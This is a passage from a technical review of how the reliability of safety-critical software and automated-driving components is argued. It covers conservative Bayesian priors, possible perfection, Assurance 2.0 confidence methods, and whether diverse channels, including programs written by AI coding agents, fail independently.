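Each kind of claim has its own worst-case prior, so it is easy to be optimistic by accident. For example, an assessor might start at even odds and then see 273 million miles without a death. Under the prior that is worst for the 95% claim, the average death rate is 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, but another prior that fits the same beliefs gives 1.13 × 10⁻⁹, which is 74% higher. An assessor who wants a safe figure for the average has to find the worst prior for the average separately. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a worst-case prior for another purpose always errs towards optimism.

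### After a death

Suppose the assessor with θ = 0.9 reaches 95% confidence after 69 million miles, and the car then kills someone. In the worst case, confidence in the claim falls to less than two in a million. Returning to 95% would then require a total of about 1.56 billion miles with no further death, compared with 435 million under a uniform prior.

The fall is so steep because a death changes which prior is worst. The worst prior now places the favourable probability θ at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, where a death is practically impossible. Under this prior, the car is either almost perfect or no safer than a human driver, so one death is overwhelming evidence for the latter.

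The floor made no difference before the death, but now it matters more than θ. Raising the floor from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² reduces the requirement from 1.56 billion miles to about 920 million, whereas starting with θ = 0.95 instead of 0.5 reduces it only from 1.76 billion to 1.49 billion. It seems odd that the requirement should depend so much on how safe the best possible car could be. An assessor can soften the result by justifying a further belief, for example that the rate is unlikely to be near the floor.

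The company might prefer to repair the car and start a new test, leaving the death out of the record. Salako and Muhammad point to earlier work showing that it is more cautious to assume the repair changed nothing and count the failure. In their example with a uniform prior, a program that fails once needs 9,229 demands in total, instead of 4,602 with no failures. If the failure came on the 1,000th demand, the program would have 8,229 left, compared with 4,602 for a fresh start.

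### Sizewell B and the number one can treat as true

Conservative Bayesian inference grew out of work on nuclear protection systems, which shut a reactor down when something goes wrong. When Britain licensed the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s, its software-based primary protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. The industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because the engineers could claim greater reliability for a simpler hardware system that backed up the software. The regulators accepted the weaker figure based on the development process and extensive analysis of the code. Statistical testing supported it only after they had licensed the reactor.

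Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recall an argument from those discussions. People were reasonably confident that the failure probability was below 10⁻⁴. They would claim only that it was below 10⁻³, which seemed so cautious that the rest of the plant's safety case could treat it as certain.

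To check this reasoning, Bishop and colleagues took an expert who believes, with doubt x, that a system's failure probability is at most y. In the worst case, the system fails with probability y if the expert is right and fails every time if the expert is wrong. The probability that it fails on the next demand is then

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

For this to be no more than 10⁻³ when y is 10⁻⁴, the expert has to be 99.91% sure. Being "reasonably confident" is far from enough, because the doubt alone has to be smaller than 10⁻³.

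An expert who is 99% sure that a system's failure probability is below 0.0005 can at first claim only 0.0105. After just 50 demands without a failure, the figure falls to 0.00057, because a system that failed most of the time would have failed during the test. But no amount of testing brings it below 0.0005. Bishop and colleagues think this limit is too severe, since most experts would accept almost any small failure probability after a long enough test. They therefore let the expert add a belief that the software may have no dangerous faults at all.

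### Possible perfection

Possible perfection is the probability that software has no dangerous fault, so that it will never cause a dangerous failure in its intended use, however long it runs. Software that is perfect in this sense may still be slow or awkward to use.

Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to support a claim that a system is perfect than a claim that it has a very low failure rate, even though perfection sounds like the stronger claim. If a system does something simple, has a simple design and has passed some formal verification, an expert can reasonably say that the designers may have got it completely right. It is hard to name any evidence that a system too complex to be free of faults will fail only once in a billion hours.

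Such a belief is especially useful for long periods of operation. If P₀ is the probability that a program is perfect and q is its failure probability if it isn't, the probability that it handles t demands without failing is

P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)ᵗ,

which never falls below P₀. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it will survive them all, an assessor must show a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵, or else be 90% sure that it is perfect. The second claim also holds if the mix of demands changes, as long as no new kinds appear.

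Prior confidence of 90% that a system has no faults would not be enough on its own. If the remaining 10% covered faults that could bring down one flight in 100, the aircraft would be too dangerous to fly. Testing reduces that danger. If an assessor's prior confidence, P₀, is 0.5 and the system has handled any number of demands without a failure, the assessor can be at least 83% sure that it will survive as many again. For P₀ = 0.9, the figure is 97%. Littlewood and Strigini's assessor, who started from ignorance, could be only 50% sure.

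Littlewood and Strigini criticised aviation for certifying software on the basis of good practice, but two decades later they helped to offer a rationale for it. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, note that the aviation guideline DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical of the four levels they list. Meeting more objectives can make an assessor more confident that the software is perfect, though it does not measure a lower failure rate. The rationale also needs evidence from operation. Flight tests might provide 1,000 flights, while a whole fleet may make 100 million or more, so they suggest building up confidence in stages after release. They present the theory as a hypothesis and propose asking certifiers whether they find it plausible.

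The idea does not extend to a trained network. BMW's engineers expect that intensive testing will always find violations, and an assessor can hardly assign much probability to a component being perfect when it has known errors. Any claim of perfection has to be about a simpler part of the same car.

### Where the confidence could come from

Zhao and colleagues have in mind a safety subsystem that can stop the car and works without machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by conventional means. To set θ, the assessor would start with the share of similar systems, verified the same way, that turned out to have no dangerous faults, and then lower that figure to allow for doubts about the records. Simulated driving without failures could raise it again.

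θ is the probability that the car's death rate is at most ε, so even perfect emergency-stop software supports a high θ only if stopping in time would prevent nearly all fatal accidents. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on the situations the neural networks get the car into. Retraining the networks can change those situations even if nobody changes the emergency-stop subsystem.

The records are a problem too, because nobody can know for certain which earlier products were perfect and which just haven't failed yet. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, studied how much an assessor can still learn from them. In a simplified example, the assessor is 95% confident that at least 90% of the programs from a development process are perfect, and every imperfect program fails once in 1,000 demands.

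| Earlier programs, all without failure | Demands on each | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% |

More programs help far more than longer records, because 10,000 demands are already enough to expose a program that fails once in 1,000. But few developers have 50 comparable products. If imperfect programs fail only once in a million demands, ten programs with 10,000 demands each reduce the doubt only slightly, to 4.96%.

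The researchers also tried a more realistic model, which does not fix how often imperfect programs fail. When the assessor stated too few beliefs, ten programs without a failure *increased* the doubt from 5% to as much as 5.7%. This can happen because such a record fits a process that produces very reliable but imperfect programs as well as it fits one that produces perfect programs, and the worst-case calculation is based on the imperfect ones. Adding further beliefs removed this effect in only some of their examples.

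For certified aviation software, Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers to imagine 100 systems that met a given set of objectives and say how many they would expect ever to fail because of the faults in question. Another approach is to count how many systems in service have never failed in that way. They admit that both approaches have weaknesses.

*On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) treats formal proof as one more source of uncertain evidence. The proof tool may contain an error, or the specification may be wrong.

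Developers often have a record for an earlier version of a car. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles from the table, and the assessor is 99% sure that the new one is at least as safe. By Zhao and colleagues' calculation, the new version then needs about 19 million miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs more than 170 million. That is over twice what the old version needed, because the assessor started out 90% sure that the old version met the engineering goal, but the only prior belief about the new version is that it is at least as safe as the old one.

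### The objection that θ is opinion

A critic can object that the mathematics rests on a number somebody made up, and psychological research on expert judgement gives this objection some support. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and rarely finds out their true failure probabilities. Developers also have an incentive to claim higher confidence, since claiming 0.90 instead of 0.85 would save them 43 million miles of testing.

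Defenders of the method reply that opinion enters the decision anyway. At Sizewell B, people settled on a failure probability of 10⁻³ without ever stating how confident they were in it. Conservative Bayesian inference requires them to state that confidence, as one or a few probabilities rather than a full prior distribution, so that others can dispute it. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues describe how a power company and its regulator might negotiate over each belief. In the mileage example, a regulator who accepted only θ = 0.8 could see that the requirement rises from 69 million miles to 144 million.

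This is a good answer to the complaint that the opinion is hidden, but a weaker one to the complaint that it is unfounded, because the worst-case prior protects only against what the assessor left unsaid. If θ is wrong, so is the result. An assessor who started at 0.9 but should have started at 0.5 would claim 95% confidence after 69 million miles, when only 68% is justified.

Zhao and colleagues concede that nobody may be able to justify such a belief about a car 100 times safer than a human driver. Salako and Muhammad still list as an open question how best to obtain these beliefs from varied evidence. The method looks more practical for modest targets, such as those for a farm vehicle in a closed area. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 miles, 90% prior confidence that the rate is no worse than one in 10,000 reduces the failure-free miles needed from 3,000 to about 830. That prior confidence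 could rest on real data, because about 30,000 failure-free miles are enough to show a rate of one in 10,000 at 95% confidence, and earlier models of the vehicle may well have driven that far.

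## The view that the argument must be sound before a number is attached

A prior confidence of 0.9 usually comes from an argument about how engineers designed and checked a car. If the argument is unsound, the figure is worthless, and so is any result calculated from it. Some safety researchers therefore want assessors to decide whether the argument is sound before anyone calculates a confidence. The most developed version of this view is Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging assurance cases. Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International, who also worked on possible perfection, set it out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020).

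### An argument without gaps

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) divide an assurance case into claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. The argument is made of small steps that each derive a claim from narrower claims or from evidence. Each step should be deductive, meaning that the broader claim must be true if the narrower ones are.

Suppose developers claim that a car is safe because they have dealt with hazards A, B and C. That doesn't follow if there is also a hazard D. This step in the argument becomes deductive once they add a side-claim, a condition that the step depends on. In this case, the side-claim is that the list of hazards is complete and that they have also considered the hazards in combination. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if the narrower claims only make the broader one likely, either the step is wrong or a claim is missing,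 and the gap may hide a safety flaw.

Statistical evidence can satisfy this rule if the claim includes the uncertainty. No test can prove that the stop-sign recogniser misses at most 2 signs in 1,000, so the useful claim is that the developers can be 99.99% confident that its miss probability on German streets is below 0.002. The test directly supports only a claim about what they measured, for example that the recogniser missed 148 of 100,000 labelled images. To get from that result to the claim about German streets, the argument needs side-claims about the images and the labels, each with its own support.

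Confusing the two kinds of claim can lead to bad decisions. American bombers that returned from missions in the Second World War had more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines rather than the fuselage, because the data came only from planes that had survived, and planes hit in the engines were less likely to return.

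Reviewers and developers also search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. An open defeater leaves the claim it affects unsupported, but doesn't make it false. For example, if some labels turn out to be wrong, the recogniser may still meet its target, but the argument no longer shows that it does. The developers can refute the defeater, change the case or the system, or accept it as a residual doubt. The case is indefeasible when no credible new information would change the decision.

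Bloomfield and Rushby call a residual doubt significant if it exceeds the threshold for concern by itself, and developers must remove or reduce it. Minor doubts are tolerable one at a time but can add up. Ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable, but not a hundred. A group of minor doubts is manageable if its total stays below the threshold, and doubts are negligible if even many of them together would not matter. Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain, and assessors then ignore them in the logical assessment.

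This sorting is hard to do without numbers. In the stop-sign calculation, a wrong label on one image in 1,000 accounted for half of the permitted 0.002, even though it sounds like a minor doubt.

A search for defeaters can also find problems that such a calculation leaves out. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, built an outline case for an experimental autonomous vehicle and checked the code of YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program. In many places the program did not check returned data, which could lead it to load wrong but plausible network weights. The car would then run a different network from the one the developers had tested.

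The approach assumes that people understand almost completely how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 paper is mainly about conventional systems such as flight controls. Nobody understands a large trained network that well, so an assurance case for a car that uses one probably has to rely heavily on the parts around the network.

### The role left for probability

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single measurement can capture confidence in an assurance case. They still use probability, but only after checking the logic and resolving the defeaters. Their current account, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025, released as a preprint in March 2026), distinguishes two uses of probability.

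If a project needs a number, such as a maximum failure probability, the claim should state it, as in the stop-sign example, and the argument has to justify it. Separately, assessors can estimate how strongly they believe each claim and combine these estimates into one for the top-level claim. These estimates help them compare two arguments, find the weak part of one, or decide how much evidence to drop for a less critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby warned in 2024 that their absolute values mean little.

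They also use probability to judge how much a piece of evidence contributes. One measure compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false:

weight of evidence = log [P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)].

In an example with invented probabilities, a program is 98.5% likely to be correct before anyone tests it and 99.49% likely to be correct after it passes its tests. A faulty program would pass 33% of the time, mainly because the procedure for marking the answers is unreliable, so a pass only triples the odds that the program is correct. If the developers first make sure that the specification is easy to test against, a faulty program passes only 13% of the time.

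How to combine several confidence figures depends on why the argument needs each claim. Bloomfield and Rushby consider three claims with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| How the claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All are necessary, worst case | 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | 61.2% |
| Each covers an equal share of the situations | 85% |
| Different reasons for the same conclusion, overlapping completely | 90% |
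| Different reasons for the same conclusion, with independent doubts | 99.7% |

The two researchers used to apply the first two rules to every argument. They no longer recommend this because the results were always very low and hardly depended on the argument. Deleting part of an argument could even raise the result.

The new rules can also give misleading results. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the doubts are independent, the combination gives 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are independent enough, and get 89.5%. Adding a second method therefore leaves the assessor less confident than testing alone did. Bloomfield and Rushby's own table implies at least 95%, even if the methods overlap completely.

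Another example attributes 60% of the risk to one hazard, 30% to a second and 10% to everything else. The assessor is 90%, 95% and 80% confident, respectively, that the system handles them. The weighted average, 90.5%, is a reasonable estimate of the probability that the system will cope with the next hazard it meets. But the probability that it can cope with all of them is at most 80%.

To allow for the possibility that the whole argument is wrong, Bloomfield (2024) gives a version of Bishop and colleagues' formula in which a wrong argument no longer means certain failure:

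expected failure probability = c × target + (1 − c) × worst case,

where c is the confidence that the system meets the target. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure of the argument for the stop-sign recogniser and thinks that, if it is wrong, the recogniser might miss up to 5% of signs. The expected miss probability is then 0.99 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00248, which is above the target. To bring it back to 0.002, the argument would have to support a limit of about 0.0015.

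*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a case about the misuse of an AI system for cyber attacks. The claim was that a dangerous function would be out of service within a week. This required operators to detect any new kind of attack within a day, revise the safety case within five days and take the system offline within one more. Confidence in the three steps was 48%, 81% and 56%, which multiply to about 22%. The detection claim also had an unresolved defeater, a doubt that would make the case fail if it were significant and could not be removed. The paper points out that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to set thresholds for such judgements, including how much confidence is enough.

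### Calculations that hide a broken argument

When a calculation replaces the check on an argument's logic, the result can be implausible. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 published methods, most of which used Bayesian networks or mathematical theories of evidence. The inventors had seldom tested their methods in experiments or against historical cases, and had usually presented one example with a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway varied those examples and found that every method could produce implausible results.

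In one of the methods, published in 2012, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues use a standard pattern to build a small Bayesian network for each part of an argument. In their example, the argument is that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. This depends on the developers' list of hazards being complete.

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence that the system is safe |
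|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% | 89.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.4% |

In the last row, the list is almost certainly incomplete, but the method still gives 86.4% confidence in safety. All three results equal 86.4% plus 3.6 percentage points times the confidence in the list, so that confidence can raise the network's result by at most 3.6 points, although the whole argument depends on the list. Multiplying the confidence in the list by the 90% confidence in the rest, as Bloomfield and Rushby do, gives 89.9%, 76.5% and 0.009% for the three rows.

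Methods that average confidence across claims have a different weakness. If an argument rests on two claims with 95% and 50% confidence, the average is 72.5%. If someone splits the first claim into ten smaller ones, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results. An assessor would reject the incomplete hazard list on logical grounds before reaching the calculation. They call the second example contrived, because each of the ten smaller claims would have less evidence and so deserve less confidence. The first reply handles the absurd case, but not a list that an assessor is 60% sure is complete, because the method has no rule for when a claim counts as true. The second assumes that people would lower their confidence by about the right amount. The 2025 report supports the new method with worked examples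 rather than experiments, so it does not yet meet the NASA researchers' demand for validation before anyone uses such figures to approve a critical system.

Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples concern belief in an argument. They did not examine the zero-failure rule or the stop-sign bound, which instead calculate a limit on failures under stated assumptions.

### Does software have a failure rate?

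Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, attack the limits on failures directly. Statistical testing usually assumes that a program is equally likely to fail each time it runs. They give several reasons why this is rarely true:

- Programs store data between runs. If a 16-bit counter causes an error when it overflows, the program can run correctly 65,535 times and fail the next time.
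- Conditions change. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and fail the next day.
- Faults cluster. In one numerical library, about 80% of the components had no known defects, so a fault in one component is a sign of more in the same place.
- Running a million copies for an hour each does not show that one copy will run for two hours.

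The leap-day example is a weaker counterexample to the zero-failure rule than it seems. Under the rule, 35,040 hours without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That claim is true, because a program that fails once every four years has an average rate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. But if testers run 1,000 copies over the same period and count 35 million hours, the rule gives a limit of 8.6 × 10⁻⁸. This is more than 300 times below the real rate, because all the copies will fail on the same day. Tests with fleets of cars carry the same risk, since a hundred cars that cover the whole test distance in three summer months will not encounter any snow.

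This shows that a large sample can still be unrepresentative, but it doesn't show that failure rates are meaningless. Daniels and Tudor accept that the usual assumption may hold for a simple interlock that stores nothing between runs. A recogniser that judges each image separately is close to this case, although successive images resemble each other and streets change.

Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on a strict development process, supported by formal proof and better requirements. Their main evidence is the record of the aviation guideline DO-178C and its predecessor. In nearly 30 years, no airliner was destroyed in passenger service because software developed under them failed to implement its requirements. When software did contribute to accidents, the requirements themselves were usually at fault. At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway partly because the software,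 exactly as its requirements specified, held back the thrust reversers until both main landing gear legs carried weight. Daniels and Tudor think formal methods can help with requirements too. They cite a trial in which a formal verification tool made by Tudor's company found all 48 planted errors in automotive software 60–80% faster than the alternatives, along with one that nobody had planted.

The aviation record is impressive, but it is statistical evidence from past service, which Daniels and Tudor distrust as support for a single program. It cannot separate the effect of the guideline from the effects of backup systems and trained pilots. It also leaves out accidents caused by bad requirements, which matters for neural networks because they often have no complete requirements to implement.

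### The risk in every approval

*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Research Council study of what evidence critical software needs, was also sceptical about testing. It found that even large test suites usually have little statistical significance at the confidence levels people want. But it did not accept a good process as a substitute. A factory can infer the quality of its products from a sample because they are nearly identical, whereas a software team rarely makes the same thing twice. Better processes can lead to better software, but the study judged the correlation too weak to count as evidence of dependability. Some certification schemes imply that following the process for the highest integrity level gives confidence that the software will fail less than once per billion hours. According to the study, such claims "have no scientific basis".

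The National Research Council still valued process records, for example to show that the software in use is the software that was tested. But it wanted developers to make explicit claims, preferably with numbers, and to support them with both tests and analysis. The numbers can differ for each property. A railway signal might be allowed to show a wrong "stop" once in 10,000 hours but a wrong "go" only once in 100 million hours, because a wrong "stop" causes a delay and a wrong "go" could kill people.

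Stating a number also makes it easier to notice when an assumption fails. Suppose a protection system may fail once in 1,000 demands and the developers expect ten demands a year, so they expect one failure a century. If the plant turns out to need the system every day, it would fail about once every three years. The committee would have operators take the system out of service, or protect the plant in some other way, until someone had re-examined the case.

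A regulator who approves the recogniser without stating a figure still accepts some number of misses. If a million cars each pass ten stop signs a day, a miss probability of 0.002 means 20,000 unwarned misses a day, and a probability of 0.0002 means 2,000. Without a stated figure, nobody can check whether that was the number the regulator intended to accept.

Words can also hide disagreement. Bloomfield and Rushby note that decision makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion. A number would have helped them. But Bloomfield and Rushby also cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on risk figures that were far too low while engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. In that case, it would have helped to listen to the engineers' argument.

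Daniels and Tudor would still leave out the failure rate. Despite their different methods, Bloomfield and Rushby, the National Research Council and the researchers who calculate bounds all accept that a claim can include a quantitative target, that tests alone rarely justify a strict one, and that the result holds only while its assumptions do. If the developers of the stop-sign recogniser reported their test result without mentioning wrong labels, Kläs and colleagues would say that the calculation lacked a term, Bloomfield and Rushby would say that the argument lacked a side-claim, and both would ask the developers to check the labels.

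## Do the parts of a system fail independently?

BMW's three-sensor vote needs only 1,000 test encounters because the engineers multiply the sensors' miss probabilities. Multiplying them is valid only if a miss by one sensor doesn't make a miss by another more likely. Otherwise, the calculated probability that the system misses can be far too low.

In the example, the sensors miss about 0.002 of pedestrians on average, and the vote fails in 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters if the misses are independent. Suppose instead that 5% of these misses have a cause that blinds all three sensors at once. Shared misses then occur in 0.05 × 0.002 = 10⁻⁴ of encounters, and they alone make the vote fail nine times as often as it would if all misses were independent. A test of 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal this, because it has a 90% chance of containing no shared miss.

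A small overlap in failures matters more when the target is stricter. Three independent sensors that each miss one obstacle in 2,450 would just meet BMW's limit for the partly blocked lane, but if they shared 5% of their misses, their failure rate would be 40 times the limit. In the freight-train detector that Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska designed, each of the six channels misses 4% of obstacles. If all six shared 5% of those misses, the detector would fail at a rate of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 1,700 times the permitted rate.

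Engineers could run all three sensors together and count the shared misses. To show with 95% confidence that shared misses occur in at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters, they would need about 270,000 encounters without one. Testing the whole vote to the same standard would take just as many encounters, so counting shared misses doesn't reduce the testing needed.

Butler and Finelli show why rearranging the formula doesn't help. For any two components A and B,

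P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + [P(both fail) − P(A fails) × P(B fails)].

Testing each part separately gives the first product. The term in brackets is zero if the failures are independent, but checking that requires the joint probability. To avoid measuring it, engineers have to argue from design and physics that the term is small. Experiments can test the independence assumption only for fairly unreliable programs, because very reliable ones would probably show no joint failures in any feasible test.

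### Programs written separately

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, without communicating. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases, and the researchers then ran them all on one million random inputs. The versions were reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.0007 per input. But two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

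Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They combined five agent tools, 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 test cases. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Among the 13 programs in Pascal, this happened 419 times, compared with fewer than three expected.

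Most of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points are nearly in a line, a much smaller circle can enclose them. Different models made this mistake in all three languages.

The published counts can be explained simply if 18 of the 48 programs share this fault and 419 of the million inputs trigger it. In that case, a vote among three programs fails on all 419 inputs whenever at least two of the three have the fault. If three programs with that failure rate failed independently, the vote would fail about once in two million inputs. Multiplying the failure rates of programs that share the fault, as if they were independent, would therefore give a failure rate for the vote that is almost 800 times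 too low.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and Ron and colleagues conclude that the technique is useful. But much of the improvement came from one program that failed 10,469 times, which the others usually outvoted. Without it, the average for single programs would be 173, so voting would remove about a quarter of the failures instead of two thirds. Voting is useful protection against one very bad component, but this doesn't justify multiplying the failure rates of good components.

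*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve language models. With five programs voting, the share of problems solved without any error rose from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure was below 30%. Even programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault.

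Both recent studies concern programs that AI wrote, not networks that interpret sensor data, so their figures don't apply to a camera and a radar. Evidence from practice is more encouraging. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) note in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that Airbus flight controls, which use separately designed software, had flown for a very long time, apparently without a critical failure where that diversity was in place. This record shows that diversity can work, but not how much it contributes in a particular system.

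### Some inputs are harder than others

Separately written programs can fail together even if the teams share no training, tools or habits. Eckhardt and Lee explained why in the 1980s. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. If two teams work separately, both programs fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

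The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise it makes joint failure more likely than independence predicts. As *Conservative bounds for the pfd* explains, one program's failure suggests that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

The effect can be large. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a tenth of those and none of the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail together on one input in a million. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher.

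Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods, so that different inputs may be hard for each. The variance then becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for A are easy for B, the two fail together less often than independent programs would. This is the best argument for combining a camera with a radar, since darkness makes pedestrians harder to detect with a camera but doesn't affect radar.

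Other conditions are hard for more than one kind of sensor. Werling and colleagues report that radar and lidar both sometimes have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from the background, and the hazard in their main example is a stationary vehicle. If both sensors miss the object, BMW's vote fails even if the camera detects it perfectly. Werling and colleagues don't give a measured rate for radar and lidar missing such objects together.

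### Modelling the shared causes

BMW's engineers assume independence only in their first analysis. In the full method, they look for conditions that affect several parts of the system and include them in the Bayesian network. They also estimate each sensor's performance for each hazard scenario, so the figures for the blocked lane reflect the difficulty of detecting stationary objects.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three sensors misses 0.1% of obstacles in dry weather and 1.1% in rain, and that it rains 10% of the time. The average miss rate is 0.2%, which gives a failure rate for the vote of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ if the engineers ignore the weather. If they calculate each condition separately, the result is

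0.9 × 3 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 3 × 0.011² ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻⁵,

or more than three times as high. The sensors are still independent within each kind of weather, so the engineers can still multiply. But they now need enough data from each, and in a representative sample of 1,000 encounters only about 100 would be in the rain.

A shared cause can also impair both a sensor and a completely different part of the car. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h in rain. The rain reduces the distance at which the car detects an obstacle from 40 metres to 30. It also reduces the car's braking from 7 m/s² to 4 m/s², which lengthens the stopping distance from 20 metres to 35. The car could stop in time with either change alone, but with both it hits the obstacle at about 22 km/h. A slippery road can also defeat a safety mechanism. If the car's backup for losing control of its steering is to brake to a stop, the ice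 that caused the loss of control may also prevent the car from stopping.

This approach handles the causes that the engineers have identified. Whether it also handles other causes depends on how they treat the remaining variation. In one of the paper's examples, the modelled conditions explain only about 48% of the variance in the logarithm of a sensor's detection distance, and the simulation treats the rest as independent noise. If some of that variation comes from a condition nobody listed, such as an unusual paint that reflects poorly, the condition may affect several sensors at once.

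The engineers can check for this by comparing the leftover errors of different components. If the errors are correlated, they can model the connection with a copula, a function that describes how variables move together. This works for frequent errors, such as slightly late detections, but complete misses are too rare to compare. Reliability engineers have standard models for shared failures, including one that assumes a fixed share, like the 5% above. But Werling and colleagues acknowledge that such a share is hard to estimate from rare failures.

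They therefore rely on the design to support independence for complete misses. The three sensors work on different physical principles, and the developers train the neural network for each on a separate dataset. They also check the training tools for errors that could affect all three. These measures are sensible, but the experiments with programs are a reason for caution. Ron and colleagues varied the tool, the model and the programming language, and many of the programs still made the same mistake. Separate datasets could likewise all lack the same rare kind of obstacle.

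### Measuring the overlap

A runtime monitor avoids the problem if developers test it on the failures it is supposed to catch. The rule

P(miss without warning) = P(miss) × P(no warning, given a miss)

holds whether or not the two events are independent. In the stop-sign calculation by Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, the monitor's detection rate comes from the recogniser's actual misses. If low sun both hides signs and confuses the monitor, that rate already includes the effect. Independence would matter only if the developers had measured the monitor on some other set of images and assumed that it did equally well on the misses.

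Engineers could test a second sensor in the same way, by checking how many of the camera's misses the radar catches, but collecting enough misses takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that the radar catches at least 95% of them, it must catch all of 59 camera misses. If the camera misses 0.002 of pedestrians, collecting that many takes about 30,000 encounters. The engineers could then conclude that the joint miss rate is at most 0.05 × 0.002 = 10⁻⁴, if they know the camera's own rate exactly. They could get the same bound directly from 30,000 encounters without a joint miss.

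So this method avoids assuming independence, but it also loses the reduction in testing unless the engineers can find misses faster than they occur in ordinary driving. Searching recorded drives for pedestrians that the radar detected and the camera missed would be quick, but it would leave out every case in which both failed.

### When one channel may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is valid even though failures may be dependent. They consider a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex and will fail sooner or later. Channel B is so simple, and its developers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may have no dangerous fault. Sizewell B's reactor protection had roughly this form, with a primary system of about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired backup.

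Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a demand. Let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect, which is different from the probability that it fails. The argument then has three steps:

1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B would always act.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design. If p_A and p_B are known, A's failure on a particular demand gives no information about it.

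The probability of system failure is therefore at most p_A × p_B. For example, if A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

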